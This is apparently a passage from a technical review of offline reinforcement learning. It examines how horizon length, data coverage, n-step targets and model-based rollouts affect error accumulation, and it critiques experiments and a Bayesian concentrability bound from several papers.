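In the beer game, a manufacturer, a distributor, a warehouse and a retailer try to keep inventory costs low by deciding in each period how much to order from their supplier. Lin and colleagues let a deep Q-network control one of the four, while the others followed a base-stock policy, ordering enough to restore a fixed stock level. To study the effect of data size, they used each training sample only once. A network with four hidden layers did badly with fewer than 1.5 million samples, improved up to about 3.5 million and then nearly matched the base-stock policy, while the performance of a network with one hidden layer kept oscillating.

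Lin and colleagues attribute the poor early results to the exponential dependence on the horizon in their theorem. But they never varied the horizon, so the experiment doesn't test that explanation. It also doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of more training. At 100 samples per iteration, 1.5 million samples take 15,000 iterations, about as many as the four-layer network needed in another run that reused its samples. The samples came from a replay memory rather than a fixed log, so coverage could change during training.

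If anything, the result suggests that the bound is loose. With two actions and ten decisions, the largest power in the bound is 6⁹. Even if regression errors fell as 1/√n, offsetting that factor would take about 10¹⁴ times as many samples as a single decision needs. If the bound were tight, a game with ten or more decisions could not be learned from 3.5 million samples.

### Adding data from other policies

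Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, measured the error in a target policy's estimated value using data that covered the policy well. In each of six standard control tasks, they trained the target policy online and used the last hidden layer of its value network as features. Each dataset contained a million samples from the target policy, plus samples from random or weaker policies.

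Poor coverage can't explain a large error here. If a log contains one million samples from the target policy and two million from a random one, no state-action pair is more than three times as common in the target policy's samples as in the whole log. Yet the errors grew with the amount of random data. The table shows the root mean squared error of LSTD, the method that solves for the fixed point directly. The true values average about 321 in Hopper and 337 in Walker2d, two simulated walking tasks.

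| Random samples added | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 13.9 |
| 0.5 million | 9.4 | 32.7 |
| 1 million | 13.2 | 45.6 |
| 2 million | 16.9 | 67.8 |

LSTD doesn't repeat regressions, so repetition can't be the whole explanation. The features may represent the target policy's values poorly in states that only random play reaches, or the linear system LSTD solves may be nearly singular.

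Fitted Q-iteration often did much worse. When a million samples from a weaker policy were added, the density ratio was at most 2, but the error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of 24 cases. The error was smaller than the difference in value between the target policy and the weaker one in only 5 cases. In some cases the error grew exponentially with the number of regression rounds. These results are optimistic, because Wang and colleagues chose the regularisation strength by comparing the estimates with the true values, which an offline learner can't do.

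Their analysis shows how repeated regression produces this growth. Let φ(s′, π) be the features of the next state with the target policy's action, and let

W = Λ̂⁻¹ · mean of φ(s, a) φ(s′, π)ᵀ,

where Λ̂ is the feature covariance matrix of the log. If the Q-function is linear in the features, each round multiplies the existing error in the weights by γW and adds the same noise term. When γW has an eigenvalue larger than 1 in absolute value, the error generally grows exponentially. Completeness prevents this once there is enough data. Without completeness, a sufficient condition is that the feature covariance one step later exceeds the log's by a factor of less than 1/γ² in every direction. At γ = 0.99, that allows an increase of only about 2%.

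Wang and colleagues illustrate the formula with 100 random features, exact rewards and deterministic transitions. The error grew exponentially over 100 rounds with 100 records, and much more slowly with 200. It is doubtful that the smaller log covers the features well, as they describe both logs doing, because with as many records as features the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is typically around 0.0001, compared with 0.09 for 200 records. Under a random-matrix approximation, the error is multiplied each round by about γ√(d/(n − d)) for n records and d features. This factor is close to 1 for 200 records and 0.7 for 300, so the error should have shrunk with a log slightly larger than 200 records.

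Each round in these experiments accounts for one more step of reward, so the results show that looking further ahead can magnify errors, as in the hub construction. But the number of rounds isn't the length of the task, and Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether the features were complete. They also evaluated fixed policies instead of learning new ones.

### Varying the horizon with even coverage

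*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) varied the horizon directly, using a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states. A wrong action sends the agent back to the first state, and every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the end. The data covered the lock evenly. If every state-action pair is equally common, the density ratio between the optimal policy's occupancy and the data is about 2 at any length, so a longer lock doesn't worsen coverage over an episode.

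Park and colleagues compared ordinary deep Q-learning with a version that uses 64-step targets. An n-step target adds up n logged rewards before using an estimated value, so information from the end of a 4,096-state lock passes through about 64 estimates instead of 4,096. They also supplied data made of 64-step segments and chose the better dataset for each method. The correct Q-function was the same for both methods.

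As the lock got longer, the one-step method's performance fell faster. The two methods fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step method's Q-values were much further from the true ones. Its errors were larger in states further from the end. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target network updates helped little or not at all.

This is the clearest evidence that repeated use of estimated targets causes errors to accumulate even with good coverage. Adding up Bellman errors along an episode is enough to explain the result, so it isn't evidence of exponential growth. If each target is wrong by 0.05 in the same direction, the errors add up to about 205 over 4,096 one-step targets and to 3.2 over 64 longer ones. Near the start of the lock, a wrong action adds only one step, so even a fairly small error can change which action looks best.

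### A billion transitions

Park and colleagues then asked whether more data would solve long robotics tasks. They used four simulated tasks: moving eight cubes, two versions of a button puzzle, and guiding a humanoid through a large maze. Scripted policies generated between one million and one billion transitions for each task.

None of four standard offline methods solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Their success rates often stopped improving well below 100%. Larger networks, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

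Replacing one-step targets with n-step targets in one of these methods, with the same network size, substantially improved results on many tasks. Splitting the policy into a part that picks subgoals and a part that reaches them helped on a different set of tasks. SHARSA, which shortens the horizon in both ways, was the only method with non-trivial success on all four tasks, though no method mastered them all.

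Poor coverage is harder to rule out as an explanation in these experiments than in the lock. Park and colleagues argue that the data are adequate because the same scripts produce good policies when there are fewer objects. But fewer objects also mean far fewer arrangements to cover. If each cube could be in ten places, two cubes would have about 100 arrangements and eight would have about 100 million. In these manipulation tasks, a billion transitions contain only about ten million basic movements, so the data can't cover every arrangement. Still, n-step targets improved results with the same data, so lack of coverage wasn't the only obstacle.

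### The price of longer targets

Longer targets rely on the logged actions being good. If the logged actions in a lock are correct 99% of the time and mistakes are independent, only 53% of 64-step segments are free of mistakes. An n-step target also averages over the segments with mistakes, so it estimates the value of following the policy that produced the log for n steps, and more data doesn't remove this bias.

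Several methods from 2026 try to shorten the chain of estimates without accepting all of the bias. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) extends a target through a logged action only if the action's current Q-value is at least as high as the best among several actions sampled from an imitation of the old policy. Otherwise it uses a one-step target. On combination locks of different lengths, this method avoided the failures of both one-step and fixed multi-step learning. *Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps one-step targets and uses longer sequences as a check. On average, the optimal value can't be lower than the reward from n logged actions plus the optimal value afterwards, so the method penalizes estimates that violate inequalities of this kind.

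The order of training also matters. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) measures errors in estimated distances between states in a small environment where the true distances are known. Its method builds long-distance estimates from shorter ones, which needs fewer successive estimates than working step by step. In the paper's tests, this advantage depended on training the short-distance estimates first. When training ignored this order, long-distance estimates increasingly used targets that hadn't converged.

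### Long rollouts in a learned model

Another way to rely less on estimated values is to learn a model of the environment and simulate many steps. After H simulated steps, an error ε in the final value estimate contributes γᴴε. At γ = 0.99, that is 95% of the error after 5 steps, 53% after 64 and 0.6% after 512. But errors in the model's predictions can build up during the simulation.

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained 100 models on each log and then trained a policy with memory on the models' simulations. Each simulation, or rollout, ended early if the models' disagreement about a state-action pair exceeded a cut-off. In the main setting, the cut-off was the largest disagreement on any logged pair. In 21 of 23 tasks with a limit of 1,000 steps, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between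 64 and 512 steps.

Ni and colleagues also set the cut-off at lower percentiles of the disagreement on logged pairs, which ended rollouts sooner. The average scores, where higher is better, were:

| Tasks | Largest | 99.9th percentile | 99th | 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 69.6 | 45.1 | 22.5 |
| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 58.8 | 36.3 | 16.7 |
| Adroit robot hand (3) | 42.2 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 1.9 |
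| AntMaze navigation (4) | 43.2 | 35.8 | 38.4 | 32.7 |

In the worst failures, short rollouts led to severe overestimates of value. This fits the γᴴ argument, but the comparison doesn't isolate rollout length, because a lower cut-off also removes simulated data from the less familiar parts of the log. The tasks stayed the same length.

Long rollouts didn't remove the need for coverage. Ni and colleagues rank their method among the best on 5 of 7 medium-quality datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. Their method averaged 28.8 across AntMaze, while the best competing model-based method reached 64.9. They tuned two settings for each dataset using performance in the true environment, as is common in this field.

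### A coefficient averaged over models

The same paper defines a weaker coverage condition. For a model m, let TV(m, x) be the total variation distance between the predictions of m and of the true environment at the state-action pair x. The model's coefficient for a policy π is

C(π, m) = E under π in m of TV(m, x)² / E under D of TV(m, x)².

The usual concentrability coefficient is the largest value of a ratio over all plausible models. Bayesian concentrability instead averages the ratio's numerator and denominator separately over a posterior, a probability distribution over models given the logged data. It cannot exceed the usual coefficient over the same models.

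For example, suppose one model has a mean squared error of 0.02 under the policy and 0.01 under the data, so its ratio is 2. A second model has zero error under the data but an error of 0.5 under the policy, so its ratio is infinite. If their posterior probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the Bayesian coefficient is 0.068/0.009, or about 7.6.

Ni and colleagues prove that the loss of the policy with the best average return over the posterior is at most

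[8B/(1 − γ)²] · √( C ln(N/δ) / n )

with probability 1 − δ, where B is the largest absolute reward, N is the number of plausible models and C is the larger of two Bayesian coefficients, one for the optimal policy and one for the policy that the method chooses. The true model must be among those in the posterior, and the proof also assumes that every model in the posterior fits the log as well as any other model does.

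The coefficient can grow as more data is logged. In the example, more data would lower the probability of the first model, which is wrong on the logged pairs, but not that of the second. Once the first model's probability falls to 0.001, the coefficient is about 50,000. Averaging over models doesn't provide information about pairs that aren't in the log.

The paper also states a theorem that the Bayesian policy outperforms a pessimistic one, but the proof doesn't show this. Its lower bound for the pessimistic policy relies on an argument that no policy estimated from the data can do well in both of two environments, and that argument would apply to the Bayesian policy too.

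A slot-machine experiment supports the idea better. The log contained pulls of only one arm, which gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. With a large enough penalty for uncertainty, a pessimistic agent always chose that arm. The Bayesian agent briefly tried the other arm during its 100 pulls and kept using it if it gave more reward. The Bayesian agent lost little reward when the other arm was worse and gained a lot when it was better. But the gain came from feedback after deployment, which a fixed policy learned offline can't use.
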